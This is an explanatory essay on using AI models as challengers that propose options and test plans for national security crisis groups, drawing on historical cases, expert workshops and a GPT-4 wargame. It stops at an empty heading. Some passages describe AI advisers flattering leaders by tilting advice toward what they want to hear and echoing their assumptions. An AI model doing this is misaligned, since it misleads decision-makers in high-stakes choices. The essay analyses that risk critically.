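# AI as an Additional Analyst in National Security Crises: Proposing Options and Testing Human Plans

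## Why crisis groups want a challenger and what an AI one would do

An AI challenger is an AI system that advises a crisis group, the small circle of leaders and senior officials who choose a state's response when war threatens or has begun. It proposes options the group has missed and looks for weaknesses in the plan the group favours. It has no authority to decide or act. The role would probably be filled by large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and respond to questions and instructions in ordinary language. The idea attracts interest because governments have a long record of blundering into disasters that someone in the government had foreseen.

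### Who decides, and from which options

In the United States, the crisis group is usually the National Security Council (NSC) or a smaller circle drawn from it. Under the presidential memorandum *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), the president chairs the council. Its members include the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, treasury and energy, the attorney general and the national security advisor. The director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA director normally attend as advisers without a vote.

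Options reach this group from lower-level committees. Officials at about the rank of assistant secretary draft them in policy coordination committees. The Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials sit, checks that the analysis is ready for a decision. The Principals Committee, a cabinet-level body, then develops options and recommendations for the president. An alternative can be dropped at any of these levels without the president hearing of it. To guard against this, the memorandum requires the NSC staff to develop further options of their own where the departments' proposals fall short. An AI challenger would therefore help the staff with a duty they already have but often lack the time to carry out.

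Time is the most obvious constraint. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) recounts that when US intelligence managers discussed a formal devil's advocate in 1974, some objected that papers for the NSC came due on very tight deadlines. Secrecy is another constraint, because the national security advisor chooses who attends partly by "the need for secrecy on sensitive matters", and the person who knows why a plan will fail may not be invited. Rank also limits who can block a plan. When the Principals Committee settles a matter that does not need the president, only the voting members have to agree, and only a voting member's formal objection sends the question up to the full council. The CIA director has no vote, so a director who alone thinks the plan unsound cannot send it to the council.

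### Two decisions about Cuba

In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The plan that President John F. Kennedy approved depended on three false beliefs: that obsolete B-26 bombers could wipe out Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army, and that Castro could not put down uprisings in support of the brigade. Irving Janis writes in *Groupthink* that none of Kennedy's advisers questioned the CIA's planners about any of these beliefs.

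Janis was a Yale psychologist who studied conformity in ordinary groups. The Yale Alumni Magazine traces his theory to a seminar in which he suggested that something similar had happened in the White House. He was struck that doubts had existed but had no effect. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, sent the president and Secretary of State Dean Rusk a memorandum with strong objections, then raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him, "Don't push it any further." Rusk heard strong objections from three officials outside the group, including his own undersecretary, but did not pass them on. The president asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately and did not ask who shared it.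 When he polled the members at the crucial meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger.

Janis used "groupthink" to describe what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He thought this happened because members adopt the group's norms as their own and censor themselves without quite noticing, not because they fear punishment. A leader who announces that criticism is welcome may therefore still get none. The results he listed include discussing only a few courses of action, often only two, failing to reconsider the majority's first choice when new risks come to light, and making no contingency plans. An AI challenger would have to fill roughly these gaps.

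Eighteen months later, many of the same men handled the Cuban missile crisis differently. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that spy-plane photographs showed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a group, later known as ExComm, that at first mostly discussed air strikes. But the group kept the discovery out of the press for six days and used the time to argue. Kennedy stayed away from some sessions so that people would speak more freely. Members split into teams, wrote papers arguing for a blockade or a strike, and criticised each other's work. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine". On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a US promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

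Secrecy kept critics out of the Bay of Pigs planning in 1961, but it gave Kennedy's advisers nearly a week to weigh their options during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the Stanford political scientist Alexander George described how a leader could deliberately set up and manage a debate among officials who actually hold different positions. The executive has to make sure that somebody speaks for each option worth considering, compensate for differences in advocates' resources, and catch breakdowns in the process before they damage the decision. George also allowed for advocates from outside the organisation where necessary. An AI model could plausibly help with some of this. It could draft the case for an option that no department wants to propose, or give a small department some of the staff support that the Pentagon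 has, though not the Pentagon's influence.

Scholars disagree about how much groupthink explains the 1961 Bay of Pigs decision. Documents, oral histories and memoirs that came out over the following quarter century suggest that Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences, and that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis believed. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) still gives the group a role, but attributes the decision to a "runaway norm" that escalated within it. There are few systematic tests, and *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* notes how little empirical work the idea drew given its fame. Esser's review *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998) describes a 1979 test in which Philip Tetlock coded the public statements of leaders in groupthink cases, including the Bay of Pigs, and in comparison cases,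 including the missile crisis. Leaders in the groupthink cases spoke more simplistically about policy and more warmly about their own side, as the theory predicts, but they were no harsher about their opponents. Public statements are only indirect evidence of what people said in private.

The contrast between the two Cuban cases is suggestive at best. Beckner's thesis, *Decision-Making during Crisis*, compared both with Kennedy's handling of Vietnam and found poorer decision processes where groupthink was stronger. But the signs of groupthink are also signs of a poor process, everyone who codes these cases knows how they ended, and Kennedy had already lived through the first case when he faced the second.

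The dispute affects how a challenger should be designed. If Kennedy's advisers kept quiet out of loyalty, a critic with no personal ties to the group might have helped. If Kennedy was protecting his reputation, a longer list of military options would not have changed his reasoning. A useful critic would have challenged his political estimate that cancelling an invasion inherited from the previous administration would hurt him more than a failed invasion would.

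### Human challengers

Governments already have people who challenge plans. A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option, whatever they believe. A red team attacks a plan or plays the adversary. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research, concludes that devil's advocacy helps somewhat against conformity, despite serious difficulties in putting it into practice. Psychologists have also tested experimentally whether an assigned dissenter persuades as well as a sincere one.

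The American attempt shows the practical difficulties. Egypt and Syria surprised both Israel and the CIA when they attacked in October 1973, and William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted analysis to include an automatic challenge to the consensus. His staff interviewed the managers who would have to work with such a challenge, and most opposed it. Some said that a devil's advocate drifts towards ever more extreme positions, partly because everybody knows he is playing a part. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no grounds to endorse. Marchio reports that the managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. The proposal did not lead to a permanent office, though it helped prepare the way for the Red Cell, a CIA unit for contrarian analysis created after the attacks of 11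 September 2001. Some of the sceptics did make an exception for cases in which a wrong majority view would have very serious consequences, as it would in most crises.

On the day before Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, five of the six senior analysts covering those countries at Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, thought war was certain or highly likely, but none of Aman's political and military readers knew this. After the war, Aman set up a devil's advocate office. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser 2007) describes a staff of experienced officers who write papers against the analysts' assessments and send them straight to the head of Aman and all the major decision makers. The office also writes about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely, so that someone has thought them through. Kuperwasser, who ran Aman's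 research division until 2006, gives a favourable account. He says analysts may also write "different opinion" memos against their own department without penalty, but seldom do.

By 2023 the office had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, but its head still concluded that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. According to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), he warned of this in writing on 21 and 26 September, in a speech on the 26th, and in a presentation to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. Hamas attacked on 7 October. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger staff would have changed anything, since the leadership was unwilling to hear that its picture of Hamas was wrong. A senior commander also threatened a border sentry with court-martial if she kept reporting what he called nonsense.

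Three Israeli authors who wrote a history of the office reached a similar conclusion. *Intelligence Supervision*, Michael's (2024) review of their book, reports that they found the office's effect depended heavily on how far the head of Aman trusted the person running it. They also describe how a handful of critics cannot get through the material from a research organisation many times their size. An AI challenger has an obvious advantage here, because a model can read thousands of pages in minutes and produce a fresh critique at little cost. It has no such advantage in getting a general to change his mind, which is where the office failed in 2023.

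### The two jobs, worked through on a blockade

Proposing options means using the facts and the group's aims to set out courses of action that the staff did not draft. "Course of action" is the military term for a distinct option with its own steps and means. Criticising a plan means finding the assumptions it depends on and explaining how each could fail. Models are also used in both ways outside war. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on models that support human decisions, most often in medicine, and sorted them into 17 patterns. Fourteen papers used a model to raise "alternative perspectives" and eight used one to supply a "counterargument".

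In the counterargument pattern, the group generally has to give the model its decision first so that the model can argue against it. The reverse order seems safer when the model is proposing options. Chappidi and colleagues warn that a human judgement in the prompt can slant a model's answer, so a group that wants fresh options should ask for them before revealing which one it favours.

Take an invented case. A mainland power declares that its navy will stop and search every ship bound for an island state, which it accuses of importing missiles. The island's ally has to respond. Its officials give the model these facts:

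- The island's gas will last 11 days at normal use, and its food five months.
- The blockading navy has turned back two merchant ships and boarded one. Nobody has fired.
- Insurers have withdrawn cover, and no gas tanker will sail without an escort on station.
- The ally's warships can be on station in 5 days. A tanker then needs 9 days to reach the island.

The officials have drafted three options: sanctions and a protest at the United Nations, naval escorts for merchant ships, and strikes on the blockading fleet. Most favour escorts.

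The model does not yet have the officials' list of three options. When asked for courses of action, it produces those three and four more. The island could ration gas at once. The ally's treasury could insure the merchant ships, since the loss of insurance is keeping more of them in port than the warships are. A neutral country could inspect cargoes before they sail, which would give the mainland a way to stand down without admitting defeat. Tankers could unload at a fishing harbour on the far coast. A naval officer points out that the harbour is too shallow for tankers, and the group drops that option.

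Next the officials give the model the escort plan and ask it to identify the plan's assumptions. It first calculates that the plan leaves the island without gas for three days. Escorts arrive on day 5, but the gas runs out on day 11 and the first tanker doesn't arrive until day 14. Rationing closes the gap, because cutting daily use by two fifths stretches 11 days' supply to about 18. The model's other points are matters of judgement. The plan assumes that the mainland's captains will give way to an escorted ship, and nothing in the file supports that. If one of them blocks the harbour mouth with a frigate, the escort commander must shoot, ram or turn round, and the plan doesn't specify which. The plan also assumes that merchant crews will sail once they have an escort, which someone could check by phoning the shipping companies.

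The officials then decide. They might keep the escorts, add rationing and write instructions for the frigate, or reject everything the model produced.

An AI challenger has a narrower role than several other military uses of AI. It writes a memo that anyone may ignore, whereas a system with delegated authority chooses the response and perhaps carries it out. Targeting software uses sensor data and intelligence records to identify what a force could strike, after leaders have chosen force or while they prepare for it. In a simulation, a model may play a state and choose its moves. A model that escalates too readily when it plays the mainland's president may or may not give bad advice to the island's ally, so results from such games are only indirect evidence of how a challenger would perform.

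### How a model produces an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Software splits the question into tokens and converts them to numbers. The model, a huge set of arithmetic operations with settings adjusted by training, uses those numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Suppose the text so far reads "The weakest assumption in this plan is that the", and the model gives "captains" a probability of 40 per cent and "crews" 30 per cent. The rest of the paragraph will follow from whichever word the software draws, so the same question can produce a warning about gunfire on one run and about merchant sailors on the next. Operators can set the software to always take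 the most likely token. That removes most of the variation, though tiny rounding differences between machines can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

The wording of a prompt can also change a model's output. Chappidi and colleagues found this when they gave OpenAI's GPT models 100 radiology reports with prompts that varied the model's role and the context, such as whether an earlier judgement had called the case positive or negative.

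Variation between runs does little harm when the model is used to propose options, and ten runs will probably yield a longer list than one. It is more of a problem when the model is used to criticize a plan. The three-day gas gap holds up however many runs it appears in, because any official can redo the sum. But if one run produces a warning that the mainland's captains would fire, and the next a prediction that they would back down, a group that ran the model only once can't know that the other answer was almost as likely.

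## What experts expect of an AI adviser in crisis meetings

Much of the published thinking about AI in crisis meetings comes from people who know such meetings well but have had to imagine the AI. They therefore know more about how officials treat an unfamiliar source of advice than about how good the AI's advice would be.

### A workshop on a blockade of Taiwan

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop they ran for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They asked technology specialists and experts on the region to discuss how the spread of AI would affect the American response to an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They were interested in its effects on the speed of decisions, misperception of the adversary, groupthink, and the balance of power among government departments.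 As the scenario unfolded, they offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain their likely consequences.

For the experts, the AI became "just another voice in the process". They immediately asked about the system itself, wanting to know why it made its recommendations before they trusted it. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human specialists at the table.

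When a China specialist says that Beijing will back down, her colleagues can ask how she knows, and they may remember how her last prediction turned out. They have no such history with a new model. Its explanation is a weak substitute for a track record, because a model can write a fluent rationale for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one. Trust in the model matters less for advice that someone can check, such as the three-day gas gap in the invented blockade, than for a prediction of what the mainland's captains will do.

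Chivvis and Kavanagh also concluded that AI could slow decisions down, although Pentagon officials had promised it would speed them up. An assistant gives people more material to read, weigh and authenticate. The scenario also included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials might suspect the video was fake but still face an angry Congress before anyone could prove it. The council would face that problem with or without an AI challenger. A challenger adds delay mainly because people spend time reading its memo and arguing about it.

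How much that delay matters depends on the crisis. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that a slow United States would always be reacting to its adversary. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that one panellist at a roundtable of more than 60 specialists argued that slow responses can calm a nuclear crisis by leaving room for diplomacy. Kennedy's six days of secret argument in 1962 fit that view. In a blockade that leaves 11 days of gas, leaders can spare an hour for an AI critique. Nobody should plan on consulting a challenger once missiles are in the air, because there would be no time for it.

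Workshop participants made opposite predictions about how an AI would affect groupthink. An assistant that attacked the preferred strategy, or checked that the group had considered all the major alternatives, might break up a premature agreement and keep people from fixing on the first option they heard. But one expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, a former secretary of state whose reputation made him hard to contradict. If officials think an AI is all-knowing, an intelligence analyst who disagrees with it may keep quiet, and the group will then converge on the AI's view. Chivvis and Kavanagh doubt that keeping a human formally in charge would be enough to prevent this.

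The two reactions probably come at different stages, since people question a system that is new to them and may stop after a run of good answers. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect training and hands-on experience to teach officials where a system is weak, which is plausible if the experience includes its failures. Officials who see only its successes may come to trust it too much. According to the Ukrainian outlet Babel, citing *Time* magazine, Donald Trump asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and some Venezuelans did celebrate. Trump reportedly decided that Grok was a "genius", but one correct answer about an unpopular ruler is a poor reason to believe the next one. Daily Pakistan's *Did Trump really Ask Grok about ex-Venezuelan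 President Maduro before His Capture?* notes that there is no public evidence that the answer led to the operation.

Restricting the AI to the challenger's role would remove part of the Kissinger problem. If it supplies only objections and further options, the group has no AI recommendation to rally behind. The AI could still steer people by making one objection sound much worse than the others.

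The workshop's discussion of misperception was mostly about the other side's AI. Chivvis and Kavanagh begin with the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that people see an adversary's actions as more coordinated and deliberate than they are. They then gave the experts intelligence that China had put an AI system deep into its decision-making and removed the humans, perhaps to make a threat more believable. The experts found it very hard to interpret China's intentions because they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen each move. Officials might then mistake a malfunction for a policy. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. A challenger could help a little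 by reminding officials that the adversary's system may have made a mistake.

### Where an AI challenger might help

In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) writes that the US military spends billions on predicting its adversaries and almost nothing on testing whether its own plans make sense. She blames the lack of testing partly on the decline of red teaming. If she is right, an AI critic would often be doing work that nobody does now.

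During the handover from President Biden to President Trump, Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, proposed an AI system for the National Security Council itself. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council* suggests archiving the council's decision memos and its "summaries of conclusions", which chart the main debates among departments. Engineers would adapt a large language model to these records and use it alongside new intelligence. Council staff could then ask it how earlier officials had debated, for instance, the danger of escalation in Ukraine. The model would draft questions for the departments and help produce a menu of options, and each department would supply data on what it was already doing. Staff could also use it to generate scenarios to stress-test a strategy.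 Jensen and Macias would keep the human experts, and they thought existing vendors could build the system straight away.

This plan is attractive because new administrations bring in new staff, who may not know that their predecessors considered an option and dropped it, or why. But official records preserve some doubts much better than others. Such an archive would include Schlesinger's memorandum against the Bay of Pigs landing, but not his silence in the meetings or the objections that Rusk heard and failed to pass on. A model built on these papers would be best at retrieving what earlier groups had thought of, so its users would have to push it for new ideas.

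Since Jensen and Macias wrote, Trump has also cut the council's staff from about 200 to less than half that, according to Ynetnews' *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown*, which draws on a CNN investigation. A smaller staff has more use for a model that drafts options, but fewer people to catch its mistakes. Former officials told CNN that the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz, even though the US military had rehearsed that event for years. The White House rejected the criticism. If the former officials are right, a model would probably have listed the closure among the risks, and so would the military planners whom the White House left out of prewar discussions.

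Panda and Reddie (2026) make a narrower proposal in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Panda studies nuclear policy at Carnegie, and Reddie runs wargames at the University of California, Berkeley. They would welcome models as "red team assistants" that help human players think through what an adversary might do next, while the humans keep making the decisions. They object to replacing human players with models, because games played by models produce evidence about models and very little about people.

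Panda and Reddie are writing about wargames, where a bad suggestion wastes an afternoon. The same help would be useful in a real crisis, but they reassure readers a little too readily. They argue that these uses require a model only to synthesise, generate and organise material, not to simulate human strategic judgement. That is true of listing everything an adversary could do. But saying which responses are likely requires a judgement about people, and Panda and Reddie themselves think the texts that models learn from overemphasise threats and resolve.

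In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute in London, Leo Keay argues that AI is valuable for mapping the routes a crisis could take, and he would not use it for prediction at all. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the exercise hundreds of times under varying conditions. In his simulations, nuclear first use tended to appear when a side was about to lose the conventional war in one region, well before its state was near collapse. Keay reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with human players, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the material he gave the model included lessons from wargames. Even so, if a crisis group's plan assumes that an adversary would use nuclear weapons only to save the regime, the group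 should ask someone to defend that assumption.

Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants AI to estimate the probability of each way an adversary might respond. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, he would supply the model with profiles of Chinese leaders, the forces on each side and an estimate of what each side has at stake. In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Leaders would treat these figures as one input among several. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be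 irresponsible not to use it.

Peters is asking for a conditional forecast, which estimates what will follow if something else happens first, and most of the argument depends on it. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. His example is also hard to check, because no nuclear powers have fought a war like this one and there is almost nothing to score the model against. The combined 12 per cent chance of a nuclear reply might persuade a president to call off the strike, but if the right figure were 3 per cent or 30 per cent, nobody could tell from the single outcome that followed. The list of four possible replies, with the reasons for expecting each, seems to me the useful part.

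Precise figures can also hide disagreement. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) recalls in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* that President Obama's advisers saw much the same intelligence in 2011 but disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. She imagines an AI system merging their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent, an example the news aggregator HeadTopics recounts in *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*. Obama would have had a more precise number but could not have seen which evidence his advisers disagreed about.

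### Vivid scenarios and agreeable advice

An AI system that helps leaders imagine how a crisis could unfold may also narrow the possibilities they consider. Suppose the officials in the blockade example ask how things could go wrong, and the system shows them an animated map on which a frigate fires, aircraft retaliate and missiles follow. After a week of similar scenarios, this unlikely chain of events starts to feel familiar, and planners write it into their contingency plans. When the mainland then moves a missile unit, perhaps for an exercise, the officials think the scenario is beginning and raise their alert level. The mainland's officials read the alert as preparation for an attack, and each side takes the other's precautions as evidence that its own forecast was right.

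Every step in that chain is believable, though human planners can take the same steps without AI. Kennedy's advisers began the missile crisis by talking mostly about air strikes. AI adds volume and polish, since a model can write a hundred stories of escalation in the time an officer writes one. The danger is greatest with a system that shows leaders a single likely future. A challenger could counter this danger by giving several explanations of the missile unit's movement, including ordinary ones, and by marking the points in each scenario where either side could stop.

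An AI adviser may also tell leaders what they want to hear. Yarhi-Milo warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis, and Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) describes a similar risk of human-AI echo chambers. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* uses a formal model to explain why knowing about the flattery does not undo it. In the model, the AI knows more than the person it advises, and its objective includes that person's perceived welfare as well as accuracy. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe. A sophisticated user can discount the tilt but still learns less, because the advice varies less with the facts. For example, if the AI calls both good and mediocre plans sound, a user who knows that it flatters still can't tell which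 kind of plan they have.

Yarhi-Milo proposes designing the AI as a "benevolent antagonist" that produces the strongest competing explanations and separates facts from inferences. An AI that tends to please its users could still raise only mild objections. Officials can make this harder by asking it to criticize every option under consideration without revealing which one they prefer.

### Reliance on AI in decisions about force

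Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, introduce a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war. They fear that leaders will mistake fluent text for reasoned judgement, defer to it, and gradually lose the habit of judging for themselves. Renic, one of the contributors, argues that leaders who rely on such systems fail to develop the moral and political wisdom they need to ask the right questions about using force. Vold, another contributor, is more hopeful and thinks AI could narrow and rank commanders' options, help them picture a situation, and offset fatigue and emotion.

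Vold's point about fatigue is a good one for the second week of a crisis, but narrowing the options is nearly the opposite of a challenger's job, and it is the kind of help Renic has most reason to fear. The AI poses a greater risk to judgement when it proposes options than when it criticises them, because a short ranked list leaves an official with less thinking to do and five objections to her own plan give her more. Officials could reduce this risk by writing their own list before they read the model's.

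Erskine and Miller also argue that models do not seek the truth and only produce probable text. That is a reason to check a model's work, but the work may still be useful.

Accountability is a harder problem, because a state that goes to war has to justify itself. Erskine and Miller worry that it may be unable to explain a decision that rested on an opaque system. A challenger's memo might help, because it would leave a dated record of the objections leaders were given. But a president who expects an inquiry may not want the best case against the plan in writing, and so may not ask for the memo.

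Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable thought that AI support for nuclear decisions could carry extreme risks. The report on the meeting recommends barriers against "function creep", in which a government adopts a tool for one purpose and then uses it for more dangerous work without new tests or approval. This could easily happen with an AI brought in to challenge human plans if a tired official, having heard it criticise three of them, asks which one it would choose.

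### Which agency owns the system

Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the department that builds and owns an AI adviser to gain influence over decisions. Developers' assumptions affect what a system recommends, and the departments with the most money can build the best systems. In Washington that probably means the Pentagon. An AI built there to critique plans might examine the number of escort ships in detail and barely mention the insurers who are keeping merchant ships in port. This could happen without anyone rigging the system, simply because its developers gave it the data they had and tested it on the questions they knew.

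Erskine and Miller foresee a president receiving several AI-generated assessments. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them protective of their independence, and each could bring its own. Some of that rivalry could be healthy, since George's multiple advocacy depends on officials who really disagree.

Yarhi-Milo worries that the rivalry would be an illusion, because the agencies may all use the same underlying models and overlapping data. She calls the result "synthetic consensus". If three agencies each misjudge a certain kind of situation one time in five, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in 0.8 per cent of cases. If every error comes from a model they share, that figure rises to 20 per cent, and their agreement will look just as convincing to the president.

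CSIS proposes putting the system under the council's staff. That would keep it out of the Pentagon's control but strengthen the national security advisor, who already controls much of what the president hears. Influence would be spread more widely if every department could question the system and if the same question were run through models from different developers. Those models may still share training material, so their agreement would deserve some suspicion.

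### From plausible mechanisms to frequencies

Workshops and essays are good at identifying ways an AI adviser could help or do harm, and one reported incident suggests that at least some of the harms are real. HeadTopics relays a report that a US military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese ship and wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear materials. American aircraft were reportedly already in the air to intercept the ship when the mistake was caught. If the report is accurate, a chatbot's error can pass through a chain of command and be mistaken for finished intelligence. The report doesn't show how many such errors people catch before passing them on.

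The Carnegie workshop has the same limitation. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not say how many experts took part, and they describe no second group that worked through the blockade without the imaginary assistant. Their experts could explain why an AI might break up or worsen groupthink, but finding out which happens more often would take many groups facing the same crisis, some with a working AI and some without.

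## Crisis games with AI and human teams

Researchers have run several crisis games with both people and a large language model. In most of them, the model replaced human players, either by making decisions for a second copy of the same government or by playing the enemy. Only a few games had the model advise a human team. The games therefore show more about what a model proposes than about what a crisis group does with its proposals.

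### The Taiwan Strait game of December 2023

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), from George Mason University, gives the most detailed comparison of a human committee with an AI one. It describes a game in which two versions of the Deputies Committee handled the same crisis at the same time. One consisted of nine people with government or military experience. The other was run by OpenAI's GPT-4, which played all nine deputies and then made a recommendation for the whole group. GPT-4 had no special training, and its only information about the deputies was their titles. Staff of the university's National Security Institute played China against both committees. The rules assumed that the president would accept each committee's advice and that the government would carry it out faithfully.

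The scenario, adapted from one developed at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is set in 2026. An American destroyer, the USS Barry, breaks down near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese vessels surround it, and small-arms fire drives off a US helicopter sent to help. The game had three turns of about 40 minutes each, including 10 minutes for questionnaires and 30 for discussion.

| Turn | The situation | Human committee | GPT-4 |
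| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chinese vessels surround the Barry | Reach the ship, using lethal force if nothing less works; announce that all options are open | Use force only in defence; open high-level talks; prepare for evacuation and humanitarian aid |
| 2 | China tells US forces to leave, moves to block trade routes, attacks Taiwan's networks and jams GPS | Stay; threaten to put merchant ships under the US flag and escort them; launch a deniable cyber operation against the jamming | Strengthen Taiwan's cyber defences; impose sanctions on Chinese commanders and limited trade restrictions; counter misinformation; prepare humanitarian support |
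| 3 | China halts $145 billion of electronics exports and moves troops near the Kinmen and Matsu islands; an unattributed laser disables a US satellite | Impose massive sanctions; escort ships if the blockade continues; defend Taiwan but not the small islands; call any attack on a US satellite an act of war | Raise military readiness in case of an attack on the islands; condemn China; find other sources of electronics; track space debris; explore legal action |

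The China team pulled back the troops facing the islands and reopened military contacts when it played against the humans. Against GPT-4, it invaded Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese islands just off the Chinese mainland, and kept up its blockade to prepare for an attack on Taiwan itself.

GPT-4 raised several options that the human committee never considered: plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, a public communication campaign to keep support at home and abroad, and an effort to counter Chinese propaganda. In debriefs, the players said they would probably have considered these options, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them during the game. This is the game's best evidence in favour of an AI challenger, but it was an easy thing to say afterwards. With 30 minutes for discussion, the players would have had to drop something else to make room. Jaffer and Jones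 also concede that GPT-4's suggestions stayed fairly abstract. A reminder to prepare for evacuation is useful, but people would still have to work out the details, such as where to find ships.

GPT-4 also never recommended using the navy to keep the Taiwan Strait open. The humans remembered the "Tanker War" of the 1980s, when the US Navy escorted merchant ships through the Persian Gulf, and proposed doing the same in the strait. A staff that relied on GPT-4's unprompted list would have missed this option. The Tanker War is well documented and was probably in GPT-4's training data, so asking how navies had responded to earlier threats to shipping might have led it to suggest escorts.

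The questionnaires asked each deputy to rank seven goals and give preliminary advice, but GPT-4 left some of these answers out. In the first turn it ranked the goals for only four of its nine deputies and gave no preliminary advice for any of them. In the second turn it did neither for any deputy, and in the third the staff forgot to ask. The staff had decided not to repeat unanswered questions, to keep the game realistic, though a real official whose assistant ignored half a question would surely ask again. Jaffer and Jones suggest that a limit on response length may explain the gaps. The same fault would do more harm in a critique of a plan, because a skipped assumption is harder to notice than a blank on a form.

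The two committees also differed in how their priorities changed. Once the Barry was under way again, the humans moved the safety of American personnel well down their list and concentrated on access to the strait and a peaceful settlement. GPT-4 ranked protecting personnel first throughout. This finding rests mainly on the group rankings because many individual rankings are missing, and protecting personnel was also the first goal printed on the questionnaire, which may have affected GPT-4's ranking. Still, a model could plausibly keep an old priority after the situation has changed. Officials who consult one over several days should tell it when their aims change, or ask it whether those aims should change.

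### Why China attacked in one game and backed down in the other

Jaffer and Jones conclude that the humans' threats convinced the China team that the United States would fight, while GPT-4's steady efforts to calm the crisis convinced it that the United States would not. The last turn complicates this explanation. GPT-4 prepared for a rapid military response around Kinmen and Matsu, while the humans, who had decided that the islands were indefensible, refused to authorise force to protect them. Yet the China team attacked only when it faced GPT-4. According to the after-action reviews, GPT-4 changed its posture too late to alter the China team's opinion of it. The humans had also told China that seizing the islands would be a significant escalation without saying whether they would defend them.

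This account of how deterrence might have worked is reasonable, but the game gives it little support. Each committee played only once, and both faced the same Chinese pressure until the end, so the difference in outcomes depends on the China team's final decision in each game. That team was not fully separated from the human committee and heard some of its conversations, so it could judge the humans' resolve from more than their orders. Its members were Americans, who may have attributed their own way of thinking to Beijing. They also backed down against a committee chaired by Jaffer, who co-wrote the report and founded and runs the institute they worked for.

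Even a well-controlled game would be hard to interpret after a single play. Suppose that threatening force makes China retreat eight times in ten and starts a war the other two. One game will probably make the threat look wise. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, points out that designers of professional wargames often learn more from the decisions players make than from how the game ends. The decisions in the George Mason game show that GPT-4 produced a broad list and leaned towards caution, but they don't show that caution was the mistake.

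The cause of the caution is also unknown. Jaffer and Jones list the prompts, the training data and built-in constraints as possible causes, and some players suspected safety guardrails. GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current model might respond quite differently to the same crisis.

### Expert teams and simulated ones

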